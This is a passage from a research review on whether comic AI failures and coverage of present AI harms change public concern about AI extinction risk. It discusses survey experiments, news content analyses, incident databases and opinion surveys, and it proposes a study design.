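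"Concern" in these results means capability, likelihood and impact, which is not quite the word's usual meaning. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes participants as "much more worried" about present risks. Participants rated present risks as more likely and more within AI's power to cause, but they rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. That is a strange answer from anyone picturing human extinction. Perhaps a scale that stops at ten can't show the difference, or perhaps few participants pictured extinction.

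The control group also read nothing, so part of any effect might come from reading about AI at all.

### The effect in the other direction

The same experiments can also test Yudkowsky's fear, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. This comparison matters most for the study of blunders. But Hoes and Gilardi's hypothesis was that existential-risk headlines distract from immediate harms, and their article discusses only the effects of those headlines. Their data are online, so another researcher could estimate the reverse effect without recruiting new participants.

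The null result for articles about extinction doesn't settle whether articles about bias or job losses reduce concern about extinction. Most participants already knew about bias and job losses, and familiar worries may be harder to displace than unfamiliar ones. An article about biased hiring software could therefore still make readers forget about extinction.

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports a much smaller experiment, run soon after the launch of Moltbook, an early social media platform on which AI agents talk only to one another. Its 170 American participants read a short article about either platforms of this kind or human-centred uses of AI. Those who read about the AI-only platforms saw AI as a greater existential threat, and heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the difference. This suggests that news about an odd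 present-day AI product can raise fear of catastrophe even when nobody is hurt, as priming predicts. The pattern among heavy users also fits the two-factor model if they are the people most convinced that AI will become powerful.

Still, this evidence is thin. The study split 170 people into two groups, so its result for heavy users rests on a few dozen answers. The comparison article was about AI serving people, so it may have reassured its readers, which would widen the gap between the groups. The agents on these platforms were also doing what their makers built them to do, so nothing in the story suggested that AI is stupid.

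### How quickly views of catastrophe move

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterward, the readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change; the data were about seven times more likely under no change than under a change. This is a little more evidence against the critics' prediction, since job loss is one of the harms that critics say get overlooked when people talk about extinction.

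The results on loss of human control, the subject closest to catastrophe, were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, which may have hidden any change. They also compared these readers' answers only with their earlier ones, not with those of people who had read something else.

The main part of their experiment, with 718 other people, compared descriptions of AI in humanlike terms with descriptions in plain language. The wording changed hardly any opinions. This makes it less likely that a news story does much extra damage by calling a chatbot "confused".

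A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have moved opinion further. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. He then took questions and counterarguments from Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

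Those medians make the change look bigger than it was. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The changes varied greatly with prior knowledge. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

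The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before it began 93 per cent agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. About half of the audience of 180 are missing from the matched sample. The study had no control group, one of its two researchers was the speaker, and people may feel they ought to be a little persuaded after listening to an argument for an hour.

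Written arguments seem to work less dramatically on people who did not seek them out. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts showed about 500 members of the public various arguments that AI is an existential risk. The average ratings of how compelling the arguments were, including a control argument, all fell within one point of each other. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates of doom the most, followed by arguments about dangerous new artificial agents. If that holds more widely, a blunder that makes a company look reckless could increase fear of catastrophe even among people who find rogue machines far-fetched.

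The lecture and these arguments suggest that an hour's exposure can shift views on extinction, especially among newcomers, so a blunder could in principle shift them too. However, neither the lecture nor the arguments set one AI risk against another.

### Messages that move people to act

The same dispute matters in practice to campaigners. If hearing about present harms makes people more concerned about catastrophe, or at least more supportive of rules that cover both, then campaigners who fear extinction should talk about those harms instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

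Researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, ranking fourth of the six themes.

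All four researchers work for advocacy or communications organizations (the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations), and they wrote the paper to help build a movement for AI regulation. They think the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But they had also argued on psychological grounds that concrete harms would do better.

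Forced choices only rank messages against each other, so one theme had to finish last even if people found all 18 messages moving. The study did not measure concern about extinction before or after people read about jobs, so it cannot show whether reading about jobs crowds out that concern or primes it. Weapons of mass destruction could also cause a catastrophe, yet that theme did moderately well. People may have responded weakly to abstraction more than to mass death.

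A single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the average for mental health. People did not find it compelling, even though it was personal, vivid and a bit odd, much like a viral screenshot. This suggests that campaigns using funny AI failures need more than concrete examples, although one message is weak evidence.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope for "spillover". A law prompted by concern about chatbots and suicide might require independent audits or testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that the pressure could instead lead only to shallow measures such as age limits.

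### Searches, grants and laws

The critics' claim is partly about institutions, which an online survey can't measure, but there is little support for it there either. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of headlines about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Well-known critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring's extinction coverage than before it, and Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose.

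However, nearly everything to do with AI was growing in 2023, and these things might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Holding general interest in AI constant is one way to address this. If nothing else drives both kinds of search, which is a strong assumption, data from 2022 and 2023 imply that most effects of interest in extinction were close to zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose somewhat and searches for copyright fell by a similar amount, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. Funders also take months to change course, so grants from 2023 may reflect older priorities. At least one institution did lean towards catastrophe. Three of the four roundtables on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with matters related to extinction.

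The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument, both for individual opinion and the coalitions that lobby governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, which seems the better reading of such loose evidence. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

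There is one small piece of observational evidence on whether attention to AI's present harms affects attention to extinction risk, which is the direction that matters for blunders. Trippenbach and colleagues charted Google searches from 2021 to 2025 and found a small peak for "AI extinction" in August 2025. It coincided with a far larger surge for "AI suicide", when news spread of Adam Raine's death. They attribute the small peak to the large one. If they are right, attention to a present harm slightly increased attention to extinction. But a death is more serious than a typical blunder, so the effect may not carry over, and other AI news that month could have raised both kinds of search.

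### A warning about bias is not a joke about glue

Hoes and Gilardi's results make it hard to believe that concern about one AI risk must come at the expense of concern about another, which fits the evidence from the pandemic that worry is not finite. If five alarming headlines about extinction don't reduce people's concern about bias, an AI's silly answer about pizza probably won't reduce their fear of extinction simply by giving them something else to worry about.

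The glue answer could still lower that fear by changing what people believe about AI. A headline about job losses or disinformation presents AI as effective, even too effective. In the two-factor model, such a headline leaves *c*, the perceived chance that AI becomes very capable, unchanged or raises it. The glue answer may lower *c*. An experiment that used only headlines about harm from competent AI cannot show how blunders affect that fear, even if it found that the immediate-harm headlines had no effect.

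The experiments also differ in tone from everyday encounters with AI blunders. Participants read that AI was dangerous, from a source made to sound like a serious newspaper, whereas people usually come across a blunder as entertainment shared by a friend, without any claim that it reveals a risk.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also removed competition for attention, because every participant had to read what the researchers assigned. On a phone, someone who stops to laugh at a chatbot may scroll past an article on AI and bioweapons, and so never do the reading that the experiments required.

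### The missing experiment

No study published in 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to read about a comic AI failure and then measured their concern about catastrophe. Two came close. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment on 635 Chinese adults that varied whether an AI risk was visible or invisible and who warned about it, but the outcomes were trust and fear of AI in general. Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, applied the social amplification framework to chatbots' false answers, but they surveyed their 811 users in mainland China only once and so could not establish cause and effect.

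The experiment would not be hard to run. Li and colleagues have already written scenarios of everyday chatbot failures that could supply some of the material. Seven groups would separate the main explanations:

| What people read | Why include it |
|---|---|
| A neutral technology story | Baseline, so that nobody reads nothing |
| A cookery writer recommends glue through a misprint | Separates the effect of a funny mistake from the effect of AI |
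| A chatbot recommends glue, with no explanation | The blunder as most people meet it |
| The same, with an expert who says the system is too weak to recognise a joke | Encourages the inference about ability |
| The same, with an expert who says the company cannot predict what its system will do | Encourages the inference about control |
| An AI agent breaks into a real company's systems | Compares a blunder with a serious incident |
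| A warning about extinction | Checks that the questions can detect a change |

Participants would answer the main questions a week before the reading, mixed in with many on unrelated topics. Asking them immediately beforehand would make everyone think about catastrophe and spoil the test of priming.

After the reading, the researchers would first measure salience by asking participants to name the country's most important problems before any question mentions AI. Then they would ask how likely AI is to cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control by a stated year, how worried participants are about it, and whether they support a particular rule, such as compulsory testing of the most powerful models. Separate questions would ask how capable participants expect AI to become (the model's *c*) and whether anyone could control it at that level (*e*). To test attention, the researchers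 could let participants choose two articles to read from a list of ten that includes one about catastrophic risk.

An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be small but worth detecting. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly 1,570 people in each group. If people's answers from a week earlier correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts this to about 800 per group, or 5,600 in all, not much more than Hoes and Gilardi's June sample. The researchers should also commit in advance to comparing people who began with high and low estimates of AI's future power, because opposite reactions could cancel out in the average.

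The researchers would repeat all the questions a month later. If a quarter of the participants dropped out by then, the study would need to recruit about 7,500 people at the start. The follow-up should also ask which AI failures participants have seen since the first survey, because new ones now occur almost every month.

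## What news and social media amplify

Outside experiments, journalists and social media users decide which AI failures other people hear about. Researchers study those decisions through content analysis, sorting many articles or posts by subject, tone or wording and counting the results. This evidence concerns the first link in the chain, from an event to its coverage.

### Warnings without a disaster

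AI had a reputation as a threat to humanity before most people had used a chatbot. On Twitter between 2007 and 2018, people who associated AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and the association became popular only after the last quarter of 2014. Experts popularized it by taking public positions, as when the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in December 2014 that AI could end mankind. Actual disasters did little to shape the image of AI risk, though automated systems had already failed in costly ways. In August 2012, for example, Knight Capital's trading software flooded the stock market with mistaken orders.

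In SARF's terms, the experts' warnings were the signals, and their ripple effects included new research institutes. Newspapers showed a similar trend. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, in which Fast and Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare.

Fear of catastrophe can therefore spread without AI blunders to prompt it. Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but existential risk still dominated Twitter discussion of AI risk over the whole period. Tay may still have had an effect, since a pattern spanning more than a decade can't isolate the effect of one week. The period also ended before ChatGPT, when few people had seen a chatbot make mistakes firsthand.

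### Chatbot errors, social harms and extinction in the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to breaking down recent coverage by type of risk. The researchers collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries, and obtained the full text of 42,853. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified 16,312 that described actual or possible harms from AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand, and the model sorted the rest.

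| Type of risk | Share of the hand-sorted summaries | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm, such as job losses | 13.2% | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 9.4% | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 6.8% | 13.6% |
| False or poor-quality information from AI | 5.1% | – |
| Existential risk | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Poor performance and malfunctions | 1.9% | – |

The shares of articles are higher because one article can describe several harms. False information and poor performance, the two categories closest to chatbot blunders, together made up 7.0 per cent of the hand-sorted summaries, about twice the share for existential risk and about half the share for economic harm.

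The dashes mark two categories that the researchers left out of the full count because GPT-4o found only about half of the harms they had identified by hand. It did better on existential risk, finding 95 per cent of the summaries that the researchers had put in that category, but a quarter of those it labelled existential belonged elsewhere. If it made mistakes at the same rate in the full count, the true share of articles is nearer 6 per cent than 7. The printed instructions to the model also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong definition.

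Even the uncorrected figure is only about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the AI articles collected. Coverage of chatbot errors is unlikely to have crowded out coverage of extinction, because it took up little space itself. Jobs, fraud and privacy are more plausible causes. Even before ChatGPT existed, newspapers gave more attention to other aspects of AI. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI in three leading American newspapers from mid-2021 to mid-2022, and found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

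A better test would be whether articles about extinction became rarer in the weeks after each blunder. A researcher could check this for the period that Allaham and colleagues studied, which includes Bing's insults and Google's advice to put glue on pizza. The published shares pool all 34 months, so they don't show such changes. They may also understate coverage of blunders, because an article counted only if it described an effect on people, organisations or society, and a story written only to mock a chatbot might not qualify.

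Some classifications don't distinguish feeble AI from dangerous AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into the categories of a widely used list of AI risks. It drew on the same news archive and months, so it isn't independent evidence. One category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covers both systems that are too unreliable and systems that could cause mass harm. It appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles, but that figure doesn't separate articles about chatbot mistakes from articles about the end of the world.

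The examples from that category suggest a political divide, with left-leaning outlets tending to write about AI's lack of ability and robustness and right-leaning ones concentrating on extinction and loss of control. If readers share their newspapers' views, those on the left would be more likely to think AI is weak, and those on the right to think it is dangerous. But these are examples rather than counts, and the most right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8 per cent of the American articles. The gap was modest in the 27-country sample, where existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent from left-leaning ones.

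News coverage can also turn a blunder into a story about bias. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Right-leaning outlets presented this as bias, alongside complaints that ChatGPT favoured the left, and the researchers counted it under discrimination. Readers of such a story might trust Google less without changing their minds about how capable AI is or whether it could cause a catastrophe.

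Researchers disagree about the tone of AI coverage, which matters because enthusiastic articles make AI look capable. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes more critical coverage in newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. Reporters' choice of sources may explain part of the difference. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it.

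Coverage also tends to present cases one at a time. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared how several channels, including news sites, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, described the use of language models in health. In every channel, accounts of isolated cases were more common than discussions of the wider issue, though news sites put cases into context most often. None of the channels discussed risks thoroughly, and the risk they raised most often was poor information. A TikTok post about a chatbot's bad medical advice is therefore unlikely to explain what the mistake means.

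### What Korean journalists and commenters wrote about

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, used SARF to compare journalists with their readers. They gathered 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI, published between January 2023 and June 2024, from Naver, South Korea's most popular news portal. They also collected 68,393 reader comments, selecting up to ten per article that had the best balance of likes over dislikes.

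Kim and Jung sorted the articles and comments by topic modelling, which finds groups of related texts without a preset list of subjects. A language model called BERT turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then clusters similar texts and lists the words that distinguish each cluster, and the researchers name each cluster. Kim and Jung split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences but kept each comment whole.

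The six largest topics in the news were all about technology and business, including robots, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. The largest topic in the comments was short selling (betting that a share price will fall), followed by smartphones, internet companies, the regulation of games, losses on cryptocurrencies, and electric and self-driving cars. Catastrophe was not among the six largest topics in either.

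To compare the risks that each group discussed, Kim and Jung took 22 risks from earlier research and turned their names and definitions into vectors as well. They then calculated how closely each risk matched each topic:

similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

Here *A* is the vector for a risk and *B* is the vector for a topic. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

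| Rank | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Jobs (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leaks of sensitive information (0.482) |

Hallucination, meaning nonsensical or incorrect output, is the risk closest to a blunder. It was among the top five risks in the news but not in the comments, where jobs made the top five instead. Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified risks but that commenters did not always take up the same ones.

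The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. Kim and Jung generally consider a score meaningful only if it reaches 0.5. The scores for governance, jobs and leaks in the comments fall below that, and the score for hallucination in the news barely reaches it. The scores also measure similarity in wording, not worry, and a comment that dismisses the threat to jobs uses much the same words as one that expresses fear of it.

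Extinction wasn't among the 22 risks, so the study can't show whether either group cared about it. At least one commenter did, calling ChatGPT a man-made disaster and saying it reminded them of *The Terminator*, in which machines overpower humans. The topic model filed the comment under cryptocurrency losses, possibly because "disaster" was one of that topic's keywords. Topic models can easily miss a rare subject this way, even when they describe common ones well.

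People who comment on news sites are also a small and unusual part of the public, and they respond to subjects journalists have chosen. YouTube users have more choice. Kim and Jung cite an analysis by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed videos about AI, in which users were more likely to watch and comment on videos that emphasised AI's threat to society. This suggests alarm can attract an audience, though people may comment on a frightening video to mock it.

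### How one large story affects the others

Most media studies cover a single danger, such as Zika or swine flu, so they can't show what happens to coverage of other dangers. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) instead studied the language of risk in general. They collected 271,854 articles from 17 American news outlets, published between January 2000 and July 2021, that contained the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "harm", "threat" or "safety". They then used a topic model to sort the articles into 32 topics.

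To find events that stood out, the researchers then adjusted for seasonal patterns and long-term trends and flagged days with unusually heavy coverage. An event qualified if it caused at least two such days within 30 days, with 15 or more articles on each. Only 14 events qualified in two decades, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and several stages of the COVID-19 pandemic.

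During the pandemic, women's health and the opioid crisis received less coverage. Bryce and colleagues call this "crowding out" and believe they are the first to document such a lasting effect. But the pandemic also increased coverage of some other subjects. Articles on food safety rose by 243 per cent in 2020, largely because reporters were writing about whether restaurants and other food businesses were safe. Coverage of job security rose by 255 per cent and of children's education by 216 per cent. Risk news as a whole grew by 72 per cent, so the space for it was not fixed.

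The subjects that gained coverage were ones reporters could connect with the virus. If AI coverage works the same way, a blunder will increase coverage of catastrophic risk when journalists connect the two, and is more likely to displace it when they don't. The reporters who covered Google's AI Overviews connected the mistakes with medical emergencies, so that story was unlikely to add much coverage of catastrophic risk.

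But the pandemic was far larger than any chatbot's mistake. Swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014, and the data breaches at Yahoo and Equifax did not qualify as major events. A silly answer from a chatbot is very unlikely to affect risk news as a whole. It might displace a story about catastrophe on one newspaper's technology page, but the study's categories were too broad to detect that. The sample also ends before ChatGPT's release and would have missed any comic story that never used the word "risk".

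### Why incident databases are a poor count of harm

To show that the media amplify some AI failures out of proportion to their harm, a researcher needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on media coverage. Many databases of AI incidents are poorly suited to this because they take their entries from the news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a commercial service that scans news reports around the world and automatically groups them into incidents. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public, but many of its sources are also news articles. An event usually enters either database only if somebody notices it and a journalist decides to cover it.

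Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how news coverage affects the record of AI's harm to workers. In August 2024 the OECD's monitor listed 600 incidents affecting workers in the United States since January 2023, with a total of 6,744 news reports, or about 11 per incident. Many were in arts and entertainment and involved issues such as copyright and the use of performers' likenesses. The Hollywood strikes had brought such disputes heavy coverage, regardless of how exposed other industries were to harm from AI. By contrast, few or no incidents in agriculture, energy and real estate were listed as affecting workers.

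Many of these entries concerned harms that had not occurred. The monitor classed 35 per cent of the incidents affecting workers as future threats, and the share was 70 per cent in arts and entertainment. An actor's fear that a studio will copy her face may be reasonable, but a simple count gives it the same weight as an injury in a warehouse.

The AI Incident Database had no category for harm to workers, so Ledford searched its news reports for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". The searches returned more than 120 incidents, and Ledford judged 57 of them to be about harm to workers. "Scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned 33, of which only 11 were relevant. The results also depended on how reporters described each incident. When Amazon's recruiting software marked down female applicants, some reporters blamed sexist data, while others wrongly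 described the software as better than human judgement.

A count based on news reports can misrepresent how common different harms are. For example, if AI systems injured 1,000 warehouse workers and studios copied the faces of 20 actors, newspapers might report 10 of the injuries and 18 of the copied faces. A database built from those reports would list more actors than workers, even though the warehouse cases were 50 times as common. Consumer blunders also make good stories, so they too are more likely to be reported.

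The people who run these databases acknowledge the problem. In the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July, the editor explained that a group of incidents from Kosovo came partly from a deliberate search of local news. According to the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for February to April, deepfake scams were prominent in the database because they were prominent in reporting. The OECD acknowledges its reliance on media coverage in the title of its paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). The paper sorts these media reports into 14 themes and describes which are gaining or losing share of coverage, which is a sound use of the data.

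Growth in the number of entries is harder to interpret. By early December 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. One entry, dated 1 December, recorded a warning that advanced AI might cause asset prices to collapse worldwide, not an actual collapse. The OECD also notes that incidents have been getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news. Entries may therefore be increasing mainly because journalists are writing more about AI. TIME reported that researchers are working with the AI Incident Database on methods borrowed from disease surveillance to help interpret this noisy data. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when more testing turns up more cases.

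Using these databases to test SARF would be circular. A researcher who measured both the harm and the response by counting news reports would tend to find them in proportion. Hospital records, insurance claims or companies' own logs would be more independent measures of harm, although each has gaps.

### From attention to belief

Content analysis can show how much attention a subject gets and how writers present it, but readers may still reject that presentation. Vicsek and colleagues point out that audiences rarely just adopt an article's view, and that their response depends on such things as education, values and experience of the subject. Many readers have plenty of experience with chatbots, and someone who uses one every day at work may read ten articles about its mistakes and think no less of it.

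Readers can also influence journalists. Editors choose stories they expect people to read, so a run of articles about absurd chatbot answers may reflect a public that already finds chatbots ridiculous. Coverage and opinion would then rise and fall together even if the articles changed nobody's mind. Bryce and colleagues did not test how the coverage they counted affected public perceptions of risk. That would require surveying people, preferably the same people before and after the coverage.

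## Surveys of which AI failures people recognise and fear

Several research teams have asked people directly which AI failures they remember, something a count of news articles can't reveal. Their surveys describe what people know and fear at one moment, so they are evidence about public opinion, the stage between an AI failure and any law that follows.

### The failures that come to mind

Li and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed their 960 American participants in August 2025. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, two for each of 12 kinds of failure, and modelled many of them on reported incidents. In one, a chatbot tells someone writing a trivia quiz that no African country begins with K. In another, it answers a student's request for a summary with "This paper is not a paper is not a paper." In a third, a "robot veterinarian" recommends euthanasia for a dog with diarrhoea.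 Seven graduate students and an assistant professor, all with a background in responsible AI, checked which kind of failure each scenario illustrated.

Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only about the task, such as writing the quiz, and said what they thought could go wrong. The rest also read about the failure and judged how likely something similar was to happen in real life.

The most common answers to the open question were poor output (27.8 per cent), such as text that sounds robotic, and hallucination, or false claims (26.7 per cent). The researchers had designed only two of the 24 scenarios around hallucination, so people evidently thought of it for many other tasks. They rarely mentioned malicious use or failures that begin before anyone types a question, such as a company collecting data without consent or not disclosing what its system can't do. Data problems and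 malicious use are common in published incident reports, so publicity alone doesn't seem to make people think of a failure. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they encounter when they use AI themselves.

These percentages don't show how many people have heard of hallucination, because someone who knows about it may still think first of nut allergies when the task is cooking dinner. But an open question is a reasonable way to measure what comes to mind easily, which is what the availability heuristic concerns.

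If people look mainly at a chatbot's output, they may not ask whether its maker controls the chatbot. Many still think AI companies should deal with the harms, though. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with generative AI's potential harms, 48.9 per cent of participants named governments or regulators and 46.7 per cent named AI companies, while only 11.6 per cent named users.

Respondents found familiar misuse far more believable than bizarre output. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays thought it very likely to happen, but only one person thought so about the nonsensical summary. People may therefore treat the strangest blunders as freak events. The exact ranking is uncertain because only about 20 people read each version of a scenario.

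The sample was also unusually keen on AI. The recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, and 85 per cent of the participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a 2025 Pew survey. When explaining their opinion of the technology's capabilities, 54.8 per cent of participants made only positive comments.

### Judging a mistake by the task

The survey presented two chatbot errors as failures of common sense. One chatbot overlooked Kenya, and another put a nut-filled cereal in a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Participants associated the first error with wasted time and false beliefs, and the second with bodily injury. They named similar risks for each task whether or not they had read about the failure. They seem to have considered the consequences of a wrong answer in that situation rather than what it revealed about the system.

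That would give most blunders little signal value. Someone who thinks an AI's omission of Kenya matters only in a quiz has no reason to worry more about AI and weapons. This is indirect evidence that many blunders do not affect concern about catastrophe. However, Li and colleagues asked for a possible consequence of the scenario itself, which steered people towards the quiz or the dinner and away from AI in general.

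Participants also tended to rate physical harms as less likely than other kinds. One person who used AI for recipes wouldn't use it for a friend with an allergy because "It could be life and death." This sensible precaution may mean that the AI errors the person experiences are mostly harmless.

The researchers did not ask about catastrophe. Before reading the scenarios, participants explained their views of AI's overall impact, and their most common worries were job losses (12.8 per cent of answers), environmental damage (11.6 per cent) and a loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4 per cent). It is hard to tell from the published counts whether anyone mentioned extinction, because the researchers put it in the same category as every other loss of life. Twelve of the roughly 20 people who read the robot vet's advice named a risk in that category, presumably the death of the dog.

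### Hallucination and perceived risk in China

Yao and Xi applied the social amplification framework to hallucination. They asked 811 Chinese users how much hallucination they perceived, whether they thought the media hyped it, and how ineffective they considered the government's handling of it. The users also reported how risky hallucination seemed, whether they intended to share information about it, and whether they verified what AI told them.

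The researchers tested two paths. The survey supported the first, in which people who perceived more hallucination also perceived more media hype, and those who perceived more hype saw more risk. People with stronger perceptions of this kind were also more willing to share information. The second path ran through dissatisfaction with the government, which had no direct link to perceived risk. A link appeared only in combination with perceived behavioural control, which is roughly how far people feel able to act for themselves.

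Neither path was associated with more checking of AI's answers. Users who felt more at risk were more willing to talk about the risk, but they were no more careful. In the framework's terms, they were willing to act as stations that pass the signal on. A blunder could therefore become widely known without changing people's habits.

With only one round of answers, several explanations remain possible. Suppose that perceived hallucination and perceived hype have a correlation of 0.4, and perceived hype and perceived risk a correlation of 0.5 (both figures are invented). If hallucination raises perceived risk only by way of hype, and the effects are linear, the correlation between hallucination and risk should be

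0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The correlation of 0.2 could also arise if worry came first. Worried people might pay more attention to coverage of AI, which might then make them notice more hallucinations. Or coverage might separately increase both worry and the noticing of errors. The answers fit all three explanations equally well. To choose between them, researchers would need to follow people over time or vary what they see.

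"Media hype" is also the respondents' impression, and nobody counted the articles they had read. Someone gloomy about AI might rate errors, hype and risk all highly. The survey measured perceived risk from hallucination, so it doesn't show whether those users had any view on extinction.

### Catastrophe beside surveillance, crime and lost jobs

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71 that included both catastrophe and everyday harms. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The answers are at least two years old.

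| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 55 | 25 | 56 | 58 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
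| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| is humorous | 44 | −18 | −60 | −23 |

The public thought the destruction of humanity and loss of control were both much more likely than the experts did. For personal risk, however, the public ranked the destruction of humanity only 28th of the 71 statements, well below AI that makes hiring decisions, and loss of control eighth. None of the statements covers chatbot errors, so the survey doesn't allow a direct comparison between such errors and extinction.

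Some of these ratings are hard to take literally. The public thought AI about as likely to destroy humanity as to be humorous. On a separate scale from negative to positive, they rated the end of humanity at −43, slightly better than AI that supervises private life (−51). People may have rated extinction less harshly because they doubted it would happen, but across the 71 statements the public's ratings of likelihood and risk were only weakly correlated (0.15, not significant). Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such brief statements capture gut reactions more than considered judgements. Careless answers would also pull averages towards the midpoint, which could overstate how likely people think an improbable event is.

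The experts' answers need similar caution. Each expert rated 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated any one statement. They were also younger than the public sample (a median age of 36.5, against 51), and 78 per cent were men, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same German sample, found that demographics and personality influenced how people perceived AI's risks. People who know how to build AI may also know little about catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

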